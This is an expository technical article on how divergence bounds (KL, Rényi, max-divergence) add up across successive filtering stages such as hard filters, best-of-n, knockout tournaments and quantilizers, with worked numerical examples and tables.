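# How Divergence Bounds Add Up Across Successive and Adaptive Filtering Stages

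## What does a divergence bound say about a filtered process?

Many systems produce outputs at random and then select which ones to use. For example, a language model drafts ten answers and a scoring program keeps the best, or a factory makes parts and an inspector throws some away. The base distribution, P, is the distribution of outputs before any selection. A filter is any rule that selects or reweights those outputs, and Q is the resulting distribution. A hard filter keeps or rejects each output, while a soft filter only changes the weights, making some outputs more common and others less. Each application of a filter is a stage, and a sequence of stages is a pipeline.

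The distance between Q and P matters because most of what people know about a process concerns P. Engineers have tested it, or it imitates people whose habits are familiar, so they have some idea how often it goes wrong. That estimate may not hold for Q if the filter selects for a high score, since the score may favour outputs that go wrong. A divergence bound limits how much more often Q can go wrong than P, without anyone having to list the bad outputs beforehand. How useful that limit is depends heavily on which divergence is bounded.

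### Log-ratios and how to summarise them

An example process has four possible outputs, a, b, c and d, with base probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A soft filter halves the weight of a, leaves b and c unchanged, and triples the weight of d. The new probabilities are 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3, which sum to one and so need no rescaling.

The log-ratio of an output is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability after selection to its probability under the base. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and one nat corresponds to a factor of e, about 2.72. Here a has a log-ratio of −0.69, b and c have 0, and d has log 3, or 1.10. Because the output is random, its log-ratio is random too, and the usual divergences summarize it as a single number in different ways.

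The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average log-ratio over the selected distribution: 0.2 × (−0.69) + 0.3 × 1.10, about 0.19 nats. The max-divergence is the largest log-ratio over all outputs, 1.10 nats. Between them runs the family of Rényi divergences, with an order α that sets how much weight the large ratios get:

D_α(Q‖P) = (1/(α − 1)) · log E_Q[(Q/P)^(α−1)]

For α = 2 the expectation is just the average ratio, 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.5, and its logarithm is 0.41 nats. As α falls to 1 the formula tends to KL, and as α grows without limit it tends to the max-divergence. Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, a paper that restates a standard definition of data privacy in terms of this family, includes a short proof that the divergence never decreases as α rises. A cap on the max-divergence is therefore a cap on everything else in the family. The converse fails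 badly, as the rare-event calculation below makes plain. (Mironov uses the letters the other way round, with Q for the base.)

The same quantities appear under other names. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), for instance, uses a "coverage coefficient" that controls the Rényi divergence of order 2. It also uses the largest ratio, which is the exponential of the max-divergence.

### What a single filter costs

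If a hard filter passes a share p of base outputs, every surviving output becomes exactly 1/p times as likely as before, so its log-ratio is log(1/p). Because the log-ratio is the same for every surviving output, its average equals its maximum, and KL, max-divergence and every Rényi divergence in between all equal log(1/p). In the example, keeping only c and d gives p = 0.3 and a divergence of 1.20 nats under each of these measures.

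*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) derives this divergence for a procedure that draws from the base until an output reaches a threshold score. It also gives a way to estimate the divergence when p is unknown. If the procedure stops at draw M, the estimate is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(M − 1), or zero if M = 1. The expected value of this estimate is exactly log(1/p).

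Best-of-n draws n samples from the base distribution and keeps the one with the highest score. An output can be kept only if it appears among the n draws, and the probability of that is at most n times its base probability. Best-of-n therefore makes no output more than n times as likely, so its max-divergence from the base distribution is at most log n.

The standard expression for KL is log n − (n − 1)/n. The derivation replaces each output with its rank, meaning the share of base outputs that score no higher. If there are no ties, the rank of a base draw is uniform between 0 and 1, and the highest of n such ranks has density n·u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of this density over the selected outputs gives the expression. For n = 10, the KL is 1.40 nats, while the max-divergence cap is 2.30 nats.

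Beirami and colleagues showed that the expression is only an upper bound, although much of the literature on language models quoted it as an equality. Their counterexample has two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Best-of-n returns the worse output with probability 1/2^n, so as n grows, Q concentrates on the better output and the KL divergence approaches log 2, about 0.69 nats. The formula keeps growing and gives 5.9 at n = 1,000. It is too high because an output with substantial probability covers a whole interval of ranks, and the formula counts those ranks as different outcomes even though they lead to the same output. The gap is smaller in the four-output example. With d scoring highest and a lowest, best-of-2 has a KL divergence of 0.16 nats, where the formula gives 0.19, and a max-divergence of 0.64, compared with log 2, about 0.69.

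How much this matters depends on the base. Beirami and colleagues bound the gap by 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely output. The formula is therefore close for long free-form text, where δ is tiny, but poor when the base has a few dominant answers. In tests with Google's Gemma 9B, it was already loose at about n = 20 on prompts such as a request for the capital of France. The formula errs by overstating the divergence, so it is safe to budget with.

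### From a divergence to the risk of a rare event

Suppose E is some set of bad outputs with a small base probability P(E). What can Q(E) be?

A max-divergence of ε answers this at once. Every output in E is at most e^ε times as likely as before, so adding them up gives

Q(E) ≤ e^ε · P(E).

If the base fails once in a million and ε = log 10, the filtered process fails at most once in a hundred thousand. The same factor of 10 applies however rare E is, and we can use the bound without knowing which outputs E contains.

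This is also the guarantee behind quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed as a safer alternative to agents that maximise a score. A quantilizer picks at random from the top share q of base actions, ranked by score. Apart from one action that may straddle the cutoff, it is a hard filter with pass share q. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the base. It follows that if each action has a hidden, non-negative cost, the expected cost under the quantilizer is at most 1/q times the expected cost under the base. MIRI's announcement of Taylor's work, *New paper* (2015), gives the examples of ten times for q = 0.1 and a hundred times for q = 0.01. Taylor also proved that quantilizing is optimal among strategies with the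 same cap on cost.

Carey shows that the guarantee fails without the sign condition, when the hidden part of the payoff can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad. Large hidden benefits may then be offsetting large hidden harms under the base distribution, and a filter can remove the benefits and keep the harms. Carey also points out that a trained quantilizer only approximates the distribution in the theorem, so its performance may fall short of the guarantee.

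A KL bound is a much weaker thing to hold. Merging outputs can only shrink a divergence, so the KL divergence D between Q and P is at least the divergence that remains after one records only whether E happened. Writing x for Q(E) and y for P(E),

D ≥ x · log(x/y) + (1 − x) · log((1 − x)/(1 − y)) ≥ x · log(1/y) − log 2.

The last step uses the fact that the entropy of a yes-or-no event is at most log 2. Rearranging gives

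Q(E) ≤ (D + log 2) / log(1/P(E)).

*Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (Liu, Fan and Gündüz, 2026) derives a family of inequalities this way, one of which gives the inequality above with a slightly better denominator. It also shows that passing to the indicator of E is optimal when the comparison uses only the event's two probabilities.

With the same numbers as before, D = log 10 and P(E) = 10⁻⁶, the bound is 3.00/13.8, or 22 percent, so it allows a one-in-a-million failure to become common.

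Little of this comes from looseness in the formula. Suppose a filter puts probability 0.203 on E and shrinks everything else in proportion. Outputs in E get a log-ratio of 12.2 nats, all others get −0.23, and the average is 2.30 nats, or log 10. The filter stays within the KL budget even though about one selection in five is a disaster. The formula does become loose for small D, because the log 2 stays in the numerator even when Q barely differs from P. At D = 0.01 it gives 5 percent, while solving the exact inequality gives about 0.16 percent, which is still about 1,600 times the base rate.

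Rényi bounds fall in between. Mironov gives the inequality Q(E) ≤ (e^(D_α) · P(E))^((α−1)/α), and *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (2018) tightens it by choosing the order α that gives the smallest bound for E. The table compares the four kinds of bound for the same budget of log 10 nats.

| Quantity capped at log 10 | P(E) = 10⁻³ | P(E) = 10⁻⁶ | P(E) = 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|---|
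| KL divergence | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Rényi, α = 2 | 0.10 | 0.0032 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Rényi, α = 10 | 0.016 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Max-divergence | 0.010 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻¹¹ |

In the KL row, squaring the event's base probability only halves the bound. At any finite order, the factor by which the event's probability may increase also grows as the event gets rarer. Mironov therefore calls such guarantees baseline-dependent, because one must estimate the base risk before deciding whether the added risk is tolerable.

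A finite bound on a policy's KL divergence from the base guarantees that any outcome impossible under the base is also impossible under the policy, as *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) observes. Few real failures have a base probability of exactly zero, though.

The choice of certificate therefore matters as much as the choice of filter. Best-of-10 satisfies both a KL bound of 1.40 nats and a max-divergence bound of 2.30 nats. The KL bound alone allows a 12 percent chance of the one-in-a-million event after filtering, while the max-divergence bound limits that chance to at most one in a hundred thousand.

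### Two meanings of "in sequence"

Once there are several stages, the phrase "filters in sequence" can describe two quite different arrangements.

In one arrangement, the same candidate goes through several filters in turn. A draft that passes a check for accuracy and then a check for tone is still a single draft, so all the distributions are over the same set of outputs.

In the other arrangement, the process makes a fresh selection at each step. For example, a writer picks the best of ten opening sentences, then the best of ten continuations of that opening. The final output is the whole chain of choices, and the base distribution at each step is conditional on the history, meaning everything observed in earlier stages. Beirami and colleagues analyse a version of this for language models, in which the decoder repeatedly draws n blocks of text, keeps the highest-scoring one, and continues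 from there.

The four-output example shows the difference between filtering the same candidate repeatedly and filtering fresh draws. A filter that keeps only c and d produces a divergence of 1.20 nats from the base distribution. If it is applied twice to the same candidate, the second pass removes nothing, so the total is still 1.20. If it is applied to two independent draws, only 9 percent of pairs drawn from the base distribution survive, so the total is log(1/0.09), or 2.41 nats. The naive sum, which adds the per-stage bounds as if no stage affected another, gives 2.41 in both cases. This is correct for the fresh draws but twice the true value for the repeated check. Under repeated filtering, the total KL divergence can also exceed the naive sum, whereas a chain rule gives the correct total for fresh selections.

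Per-stage bounds are useful mainly because testing a finished pipeline for rare failures takes many runs, and the tests must be repeated whenever a filter changes. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a process fails at most once in a hundred thousand runs takes about 300,000 runs without a failure. *SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025), a method for training robots and other control systems, avoids repeating the tests for each new policy. It tests only a trusted base policy, then limits the factor by which a new policy may raise the probability of any action at any step. If that factor is at most α, the new policy's risk over T steps is at most α^T times the base risk. This bound is known before the new policy is trained.

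A measure that composes is also useful in practice because different people build different stages. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) argue in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that, for statistical procedures, such a measure lets one reason about a whole chain of analyses by examining only its components. They stress that most measures of stability do not compose, and that steps which are each sound on fresh data can mislead when an analyst chains them on the same data.

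Even when the bounds combine, the total can be too loose to be useful. Over 100 steps, a cap of 1.01 per step multiplies the base risk by at most 2.7, but a cap of 1.1 allows a factor of nearly 14,000, so Cloete and colleagues recommend their bound for short episodes. Quantilizers have the same problem. With q = 0.1, six successive decisions allow a factor of a million, which could turn a one-in-a-million failure into a certainty. MIRI warned in its announcement that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

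## What happens when the same candidate passes several filters?

When the same candidate goes through every stage, its distribution changes from P to Q₁ after stage one, then to Q₂ after stage two. Stage two receives its candidates from Q₁, so its divergence is that of Q₂ from Q₁, while the total divergence is that of Q₂ from P. Whether the stage divergences add up to the total depends on the kind of filter and on which divergence is used.

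### Hard filters

Suppose stage one keeps the outputs in a set A and stage two keeps those in a set B. A candidate survives if it lies in both sets, which happens under the base with probability P(A) · P(B given A). The two stages together amount to one hard filter with that pass share, so the total cost is

log 1/P(A) + log 1/P(B given A).

The total divergence is exactly the sum of the divergences from each stage, provided that each pass rate is measured among the candidates that reach that stage. This holds for any number of hard filters and for every Rényi divergence. Reordering the filters can change each filter's share of the total but not the total.

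The sum can be wrong when people measure each filter separately on base outputs. The four outputs a, b, c and d from earlier have base probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. An accuracy check keeps c and d, which gives a divergence of 1.20 nats. A tone check keeps b and c, which make up half of all base outputs, so its divergence when used alone is 0.69 nats. Adding the two gives 1.90. But two-thirds of the outputs that pass the accuracy check also pass the tone check, so the tone check adds only 0.41 nats when it comes second, and the actual total is log 5, or 1.61 nats.

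If a length check that keeps a and d replaces the tone check, the naive sum is still 1.90, because the length check also passes half of the base outputs. But only a third of the accurate drafts have the right length, so the actual total is log 10, or 2.30. Adding the filters' stand-alone divergences overstates the total when passing one filter makes a candidate more likely to pass the other, and understates it when passing one makes it less likely to pass the other. The sum is exact if the two checks are independent under the base.

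The filters' stand-alone pass rates only narrow the total divergence to a wide range. The total is at least the larger of the two stand-alone divergences, and it is infinite if no output passes both filters. The total is easier to bound for lenient filters, because together they cannot reject more than the sum of the shares they reject separately. Two filters that each reject 1 percent of base outputs produce a total divergence of at most log(1/0.98), or 0.0202 nats, while their stand-alone divergences add up to 0.0201. For two filters that each reject 40 percent, the upper bound is 1.61 nats and the sum is 1.02.

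### Why max-divergence adds and KL does not

With soft filters, the log-ratios of any single output still add:

log Q₂(x)/P(x) = log Q₂(x)/Q₁(x) + log Q₁(x)/P(x).

For the max-divergence this is nearly all one needs. If stage one makes no output more than e^(ε₁) times as likely, and stage two makes none more than e^(ε₂) times as likely as it was after stage one, then for every x

Q₂(x) ≤ e^(ε₂) · Q₁(x) ≤ e^(ε₁+ε₂) · P(x).

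Max-divergence therefore obeys the triangle inequality, D_∞(Q₂‖P) ≤ D_∞(Q₂‖Q₁) + D_∞(Q₁‖P), and repeating the argument extends the bound to any number of stages. This upper bound can exceed the total divergence because the output whose probability grows by the largest factor at one stage may not be the one that grows most at another.

For KL, average the same identity over the final distribution:

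D(Q₂‖P) = D(Q₂‖Q₁) + E_Q₂[log Q₁/P].

The last term looks like the cost of stage one, but it isn't. D(Q₁‖P) averages stage one's log-ratio over the outputs of stage one, while this term averages it over the outputs that come out at the end. The true total therefore exceeds the naive sum by

E_Q₂[log Q₁/P] − E_Q₁[log Q₁/P].

This excess is positive if stage two favours outputs that stage one made more common, and negative if it favours outputs that stage one made less common. *On the Search Algorithm for the Output Distribution* (2016), a paper about the capacity of communication channels, expresses the same condition as the sign of an inner product and presents it as a Pythagorean theorem. The comparison with geometry fits because KL behaves much more like a squared distance than like a distance. In a triangle, the square of one side can be larger or smaller than the sum of the squares of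 the other two, depending on the angle between them.

The soft filter from the four-output example, which halves the weight of a and triples that of d, shows that the naive sum can be too low or too high. Applying it once gives a divergence of 0.19 nats. Applying it again and rescaling gives probabilities of 0.07, 0.20, 0.13 and 0.60. The second pass adds 0.21 to the naive sum, making it 0.40, but the true total is 0.82. If the second stage instead restores the base distribution, its divergence is 0.17, so the naive sum is 0.36 and the true total is zero. In both cases the max-divergences sum to log 3 + log 2, or 1.79, which is exact for the repeated filter but far too high for the reversed one.

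The formula for the excess also shows why the stages' KL divergences add exactly whenever every stage before the last is a hard filter, even if the last is soft. After a hard filter, every surviving output has the same log-ratio, so the average log-ratio is the same under any distribution over the survivors.

Developers can sometimes estimate the missing term directly instead of bounding it. If stage one is a fine-tuned language model, its developers can compute both Q₁(x) and P(x) for any text x, then average the log-ratio over a sample of final outputs. They would have to repeat the estimate whenever stage two changes.

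### A knockout tournament

Suppose 1,024 entrants, each an independent draw from the base, play a knockout tournament in which the higher score always wins. A first-round winner is the better of two base draws, a second-round winner is the better of two first-round winners, and so on for ten rounds. Each round therefore applies best-of-2 to the distribution left by the previous round.

If there are no ties and no single output has appreciable probability, the KL divergence of best-of-2 from the original distribution is log 2 − 1/2, or 0.193 nats. Adding this over ten rounds gives 1.93 nats. But the champion is the best of all 1,024 entrants, and the KL divergence of best-of-1,024 is log 1,024 − 1,023/1,024, or 5.93 nats, so the sum misses two-thirds of the total. The max-divergence is log 2 per round, which adds up to exactly log 1,024, or 6.93 nats, over ten rounds. It adds exactly because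 the probability of the highest-ranked outputs grows by the full factor of 2 in every round.

The same calculation works for any two best-of-n stages. The best of n base draws has a rank of at most u with probability uⁿ, and the best of m such winners has one with probability u^(nm). So the two stages together are a best-of-nm, and subtracting the separate KL costs from the total gives

Selecting the best of n candidates has a KL divergence bound of log n − (n − 1)/n. The bound for selecting the best of nm candidates exceeds the sum of the bounds for the best of n and the best of m by (1 − 1/n)(1 − 1/m): [log nm − (nm − 1)/nm] − [log n − (n − 1)/n] − [log m − (m − 1)/m] = (1 − 1/n)(1 − 1/m).

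With two stages, the total divergence exceeds the sum of the per-stage divergences by 0.25 nats for best-of-2 and 0.81 for best-of-10, and this excess never reaches 1. In a long pipeline, the excess accumulates. Each round of the tournament diverges from its own input by only 0.193 nats, but the second round adds 0.44 nats to the total, the third adds 0.57, and later rounds add close to 0.69 each. An output of rank u has a first-round log-ratio of log 2u. This log-ratio averages 0.193 over first-round winners but 0.692 over champions, because champions nearly always have ranks close to 1.

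Putting the naive sum into the KL bound on rare events would give a one-in-a-million failure at most a 19 percent chance after the tournament, but the correct total gives a bound of 48 percent. Max-divergence adds correctly and here gives a much tighter bound, about 0.1 percent.

The figures change a good deal when a few outputs dominate the base. For a tournament on the two-output base that Beirami and colleagues used as a counterexample, the best-of-n formula gives the same naive sum as before, 1.93, but the true total is 0.69. The actual KL divergences of the rounds add up to only 0.31. Using the formula at each stage can therefore hide the failure of KL to add, because the formula's overestimate is larger than the underestimate from summing the actual divergences.

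*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) describes one such pipeline, from Google DeepMind, which trains a language model to imitate its own best-of-n outputs so that a single draw will be about as good as the best of n. Sessa and colleagues note that a large n makes the training target take more compute to sample and more sensitive to errors in the estimated ranks, so their method uses a small n, such as 2, and repeats the process from the trained model. They justify this with the tournament identity, which states that M rounds of best-of-n equal one round of best-of-n^M. *Faster WIND* (2024) proves the same for repeated rounds without mixing in anything else. It also studies a variant with mixing, which converges to a policy that balances winning comparisons against KL divergence from the original model.

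*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes an alternative to these repeated rounds, in which developers keep a best-of-n step with fixed n at inference and train the model to work well with it. This pipeline still has a soft stage followed by best-of-n, so adding the KL figures for training and selection can again underestimate the total.

### A rare event hidden in a small average

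The tournament's naive sum is off by a factor of three. The error can be much larger when stage one assigns a small probability to an extremely rare outcome.

Let E be an event with base probability e^(−100), about 4 × 10^(−44). A particular passage of a hundred tokens has roughly this probability if each token (a word or piece of a word) has a probability of about 1/e given the ones before it. Stage one raises the probability of E to 0.01 and scales down the probabilities of all other outputs proportionally. Outputs in E get a log-ratio of 95.4 nats, but they make up only one output in a hundred, so the KL divergence from the base is 0.94 nats. Stage two is a hard filter that keeps only E. It passes one candidate in a hundred, so the KL divergence of its output from stage one's output is log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

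The final distribution is the base conditioned on E, so the true total is 100 nats, while the naive sum is only 5.5. Every output that survives stage two has a stage-one log-ratio of 95.4, which the stage-one average had diluted. Adding the max-divergences gives 95.4 + 4.6 = 100 nats, the exact total, and the first term would have exposed the danger at stage one.

No formula can give a finite bound on the total KL divergence, from the base distribution to the final one, using only the KL divergences of the two stages. Suppose an event E has base probability e^(−10,000), stage one raises it to 0.0001, and stage two raises it to 0.1. The st-by-stage divergences are about 1.0 and 0.6 nats, but the total is about 1,000. If E is made rarer and the probabilities after each stage are adjusted to match, the total can grow without limit while neither stage's divergence increases. A valid bound therefore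 also needs either a stronger certificate for stage one or a restriction on the distributions.

### Bounds that do hold

The simplest repair replaces the troublesome average with a maximum. The average of log Q₁/P over the final outputs cannot exceed its largest value, so

D(Q₂‖P) ≤ D(Q₂‖Q₁) + D_∞(Q₁‖P).

A longer pipeline needs a bound on max-divergence at every stage except the last, where a KL bound is enough. Mironov proves the corresponding inequality for Rényi divergences, D_α(Q₂‖P) ≤ D_α(Q₂‖Q₁) + D_∞(Q₁‖P). Taking α → 1 gives the KL version above, and taking α → ∞ gives the triangle inequality for max-divergence.

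The stronger certificate has to sit on the earlier stage. Mironov also gives the inequality with the roles exchanged,

D_α(Q₂‖P) ≤ α/(α − 1) · D_∞(Q₂‖Q₁) + D_α(Q₁‖P),

and here the factor α/(α − 1) grows without limit as α approaches 1, so nothing remains for KL. The e^(−100) example shows that this isn't a weakness of the proof. Stage two there has a max-divergence of only 4.6 nats, and the total is still 100.

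Both inequalities are special cases of what Mironov calls a weak triangle inequality. For any p and q above 1 with 1/p + 1/q = 1,

D_α(Q₂‖P) ≤ (α − 1/p)/(α − 1) · D_(pα)(Q₂‖Q₁) + D_(q(α−1/p))(Q₁‖P).

The proof writes the ratio inside the Rényi formula as a product, with one factor for each stage. It then applies Hölder's inequality, which bounds the average of a product by averages of powers of its factors, and those powers raise the orders required. With α = 2 and p = q = 2, a bound at order 2 requires a stage-two bound at order 4, multiplied by 1.5, and a stage-one bound at order 3. If one applies this version repeatedly along a pipeline, the order required of the earlier stages rises from 3 to 5 to 9 to 17 as one works backwards from the last stage. In a ten-stage pipeline, the certificate for stage one must hold at order 513, which is practically a cap on max-divergence.

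There is a gentler option if the conclusion only has to be about KL. The Donsker–Varadhan formula, a standard tool in information theory, implies that for any function g of the output

E_Q₂[g] ≤ D(Q₂‖Q₁) + log E_Q₁[e^g].

Setting g = (α − 1) · log Q₁/P turns the last term into (α − 1) · D_α(Q₁‖P). Dividing by α − 1 and adding the cost of stage two gives

D(Q₂‖P) ≤ α/(α − 1) · D(Q₂‖Q₁) + D_α(Q₁‖P).

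At α = 2, one doubles the KL cost of stage two and measures stage one at Rényi order 2.

Chewi and Wibisono (2026), in *Complexity of Non-Log-Concave Sampling in Fisher Information*, needed a substitute for the triangle inequality for a different reason. They study an algorithm that draws samples from complicated distributions, and a computer can carry out each of its steps only approximately. They therefore had to show that a small error at a step raises the KL divergence from the target only slightly. Starting from the same decomposition as above, they prove

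D(Q₂‖P) ≤ D(Q₂‖Q₁) + D(Q₁‖P) + (2 + D₂(Q₁‖P)) · √(e^(D₂(Q₂‖Q₁)) − 1).

The last term is a ceiling on the excess, and it vanishes as stage two approaches doing nothing.

The table compares these bounds on three examples. For the tournament, the first nine rounds count as one stage and the final as the other.

| Estimate of the total KL, in nats | Four-output filter applied twice | Nine rounds, then the final | Event of probability e^(−100) |
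|---|---|---|---|
| True total | 0.82 | 5.93 | 100 |
| Naive sum of KL costs | 0.40 | 5.43 | 5.5 |
| Twice KL for stage two, Rényi order 2 for stage one | 0.82 | 5.93 | 100 |
| KL for stage two, max-divergence for stage one | 1.31 | 6.43 | 100 |
| Max-divergence for both | 1.79 | 6.93 | 100 |
| Chewi and Wibisono | 2.00 | 9.79 | 929 |

The order-2 bound does well here because, in each example, stage two reinforces stage one in roughly the proportions that make the inequality tight. If stage two instead undoes stage one in the four-output example, the bound gives 0.74 when the true total is zero. Chewi and Wibisono's inequality does badly because it was meant for small second stages, and none of these is small.

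### Gaussian distributions

Restricting the distributions also works. The e^(−100) example depends on a remote, isolated spike of probability, which a Gaussian (a bell curve, in any number of dimensions) cannot have.

The easiest case is a base with mean 0 and variance 1, and filters that only move the mean. A shift of s costs s²/2 nats. Two shifts s and t in the same direction cost (s + t)²/2, and in terms of the separate costs ε₁ and ε₂ this is

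ε₁ + ε₂ + 2√(ε₁ε₂).

So the square roots of the divergences add when the shifts point in the same direction. Ten equal shifts of 0.01 nats each give a total divergence of 1 nat, whereas adding the divergences directly would give 0.1 nats. A small late stage can also add much more than its own divergence. After a stage of 1 nat, a further shift of only 0.0001 nats adds about 0.02 nats to the total, two hundred times its own divergence. If the shifts are at right angles, because the filters select for unrelated features, the divergences themselves add.

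Filters can also change the variance, which makes the worst case worse. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Properties of Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions*, proved the first general bound for three Gaussians, which for small costs is about 3ε₁ + 3ε₂ + 2√(ε₁ε₂). They wanted a result that depends only on the caps, because in their applications nobody knows the parameters of the distributions until a model has finished training. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relaxed Triangle Inequality for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions*, then found the exact supremum, the lowest ceiling that always holds:

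ε₁ + ε₂ + ½(w₁ − 1)(w₂ − 1),

where w₁ is the solution above 1 of w − log w = 1 + 2ε₁, and w₂ is the same for ε₂. It holds in any number of dimensions. For small costs it reduces to ε₁ + ε₂ + 2√(ε₁ε₂), the same as for two shifts of the mean, and for two equal costs that is half the earlier bound.

| KL cost of each stage | Naive sum | Two shifts of the mean | Exact supremum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.0041 |
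| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.043 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 8.14 |

Xiao and colleagues show that the pipeline reaches the supremum only when all three distributions have the same mean and each stage widens the spread along the same single direction. They suggest using the result to extend one-step safety guarantees to several steps in reinforcement learning, where a controller's actions often follow a Gaussian. The result doesn't apply to most of the filters discussed so far, since neither a hard filter nor best-of-n turns a Gaussian into another Gaussian.

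### When the KL sum is a lower bound

A classical theorem identifies a large class of pipelines in which the naive sum of KL costs is never too high. Take a set of distributions that is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members, such as all distributions with an average score of at least 7. The information projection of P onto the set is the member with the smallest KL divergence from P. Csiszar (1975), in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*, showed that if Q₁ is this projection and Q₂ is any other member of the set, then

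D(Q₂‖P) ≥ D(Q₂‖Q₁) + D(Q₁‖P).

This is the Pythagorean inequality for KL divergence. The proof is short when there are finitely many outputs. Mixing a little of Q₂ into Q₁ gives a distribution that is still in the set, so its divergence from P cannot be smaller than that of Q₁. The rate of change of the divergence at the start of the mixing therefore cannot be negative. That rate is E_Q₂[log Q₁/P] − E_Q₁[log Q₁/P], which is the excess from earlier in this section. *The Entropy Method in Large Deviation Theory* (2022) states that Q₁ is the projection if and only if the inequality holds for every member of the set.

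A hard filter fits this description. The distributions that put all their probability on A form a convex set, and the closest one to P is P conditioned on A. The inequality becomes an equality here, as it generally does when the set is defined by a finite number of exact linear constraints, such as fixed values for certain averages.

Language models give a case with a strict inequality. Developers often train a model to maximise its average reward minus β times its KL divergence from the base. As Sessa and colleagues recall, the ideal solution gives each output a probability proportional to P(x) · e^(r(x)/β), where r is the reward. This is also the information projection of P onto the distributions whose average reward is at least as high as the trained model's. Its log-ratio is r/β minus a constant, so the excess has a simple form:

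(average reward after stage two − average reward after stage one) / β.

With β = 0.1, a later best-of-n step that raises the average reward by 0.3 adds 3 nats beyond the naive sum. A later safety check that leaves the average reward unchanged adds exactly its own divergence. If the check lowers the average reward, the final distribution falls outside the set and the naive sum is too high. Best-of-n follows the same pattern. Sessa and colleagues show that it solves this training problem when the reward is the logarithm of an output's rank and β is 1/(n − 1), provided no output has appreciable probability. Substituting this reward and β into the formula gives (1 − 1/n)(1 − 1/m) again.

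The theorem applies only if the set is convex, the closest member exists and has a finite divergence from P, stage one produces exactly that member, and the output of stage two stays in the set. Real training only approximates the ideal solution, so for a real model the inequality is only a guide to the likely sign of the error. Even when all the conditions hold, a lower bound cannot show that the total divergence is within a budget, because the true total may be far above the bound.

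Van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, prove that the inequality extends to every positive finite order α if convexity is redefined using a kind of power mean instead of ordinary mixtures. Equality can fail for orders below 1, and *Projection Theorems for the Rényi Divergence on α-Convex Sets* (2015) gives a counterexample.

When the stages are exact projections, their KL divergences can also sum to an exact total over a long pipeline. Survey statisticians reweight a sample so that its age groups match the population, then reweight it to match the regions. The second step slightly disturbs the ages, so they adjust the ages again and keep alternating. Each adjustment is a projection onto a set defined by linear constraints. Let P be the starting weights and Q* a distribution that matches both the ages and the regions. By the equality, each adjustment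 reduces the divergence of Q* from the current weights by exactly the divergence of the new weights from the old. Csiszar proved that iterations of this kind converge to the distribution closest to P that satisfies all the constraints. If Q* is that limit, the remaining divergence shrinks to zero, and the divergences of all the adjustments sum to D(Q*‖P).

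## When do KL costs add exactly?

KL divergences add without correction when each stage makes a new selection and leaves the earlier ones unchanged, as when a writer picks an opening sentence, then a sentence to follow it, and so on. The output is the whole history x₁, x₂, …, x_T. The base draws step t from P(x_t | x_<t), where x_<t is all the steps before t, and the filter at that step replaces this distribution with Q(x_t | x_<t).

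### The chain rule

The probability of a history is the product of the probabilities of its steps, under Q and under P alike. The log-ratio of the history is therefore the sum of the log-ratios of its steps:

log Q(x₁, …, x_T)/P(x₁, …, x_T) = Σ_t log Q(x_t | x_<t)/P(x_t | x_<t).

Averaging both sides over Q gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

D(Q‖P) = Σ_t E_Q[ D( Q(· | x_<t) ‖ P(· | x_<t) ) ].

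Each term is the KL cost of one stage, computed for each history and then averaged over the histories that the selected process produces. Averaging over the base's histories would generally give a different number.

Suppose a pipeline draws twice from the four outputs a, b, c and d. The first stage applies the soft filter that halves the weight of a and triples that of d, which gives a KL divergence of 0.19 nats. The second stage acts only if the first output was d. It then keeps only c and d, which gives a KL divergence of 1.20 nats. The selected process Q starts with d in 30 percent of runs, so the total is 0.19 + 0.3 × 1.20, or 0.55 nats. Averaging the log-ratios of whole histories under Q gives the same total. The log-ratio is −0.69 for histories that start with a, 0 for those that start with b or c, and log 3 + log(1/0.3), or 2.30, for those that start with d.

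For max-divergence, the total is the largest sum of log-ratios along any single history. It can't exceed the sum of the largest log-ratios at each stage. In the example the two are equal, at 2.30 nats, because the output that gains most at stage one also triggers stage two. If stage two acted after output a instead, the largest total along a history would be 1.10, while the sum of the stage maxima would still be 2.30.

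The Rényi divergences in between have no such averaging rule. Altschuler and Chewi (2024), in *Shifted Composition III*, a paper on the errors of simulated random processes, replace the average with the largest conditional divergence over all histories. In the first example, the total at order 2 is 1.28 nats. Averaging stage two's divergence, as the KL rule does, would give 0.77, which is too low. Taking its largest value gives 1.61, a valid upper bound.

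### Why repeated filtering is different

KL divergences add exactly when each stage makes a fresh selection. The second stage's divergence compares its choice of x₂ with the base's own next step from the same history, not with the output of stage one. The first stage's log-ratio depends only on x₁, and the second stage can't change how often each x₁ occurs because it only appends x₂. The average of the first log-ratio is therefore the same over finished histories as it was straight after stage one. When one candidate passes two filters, the second filter changes how often the first filter's outputs occur, so this average can change and the KL sum can fail.

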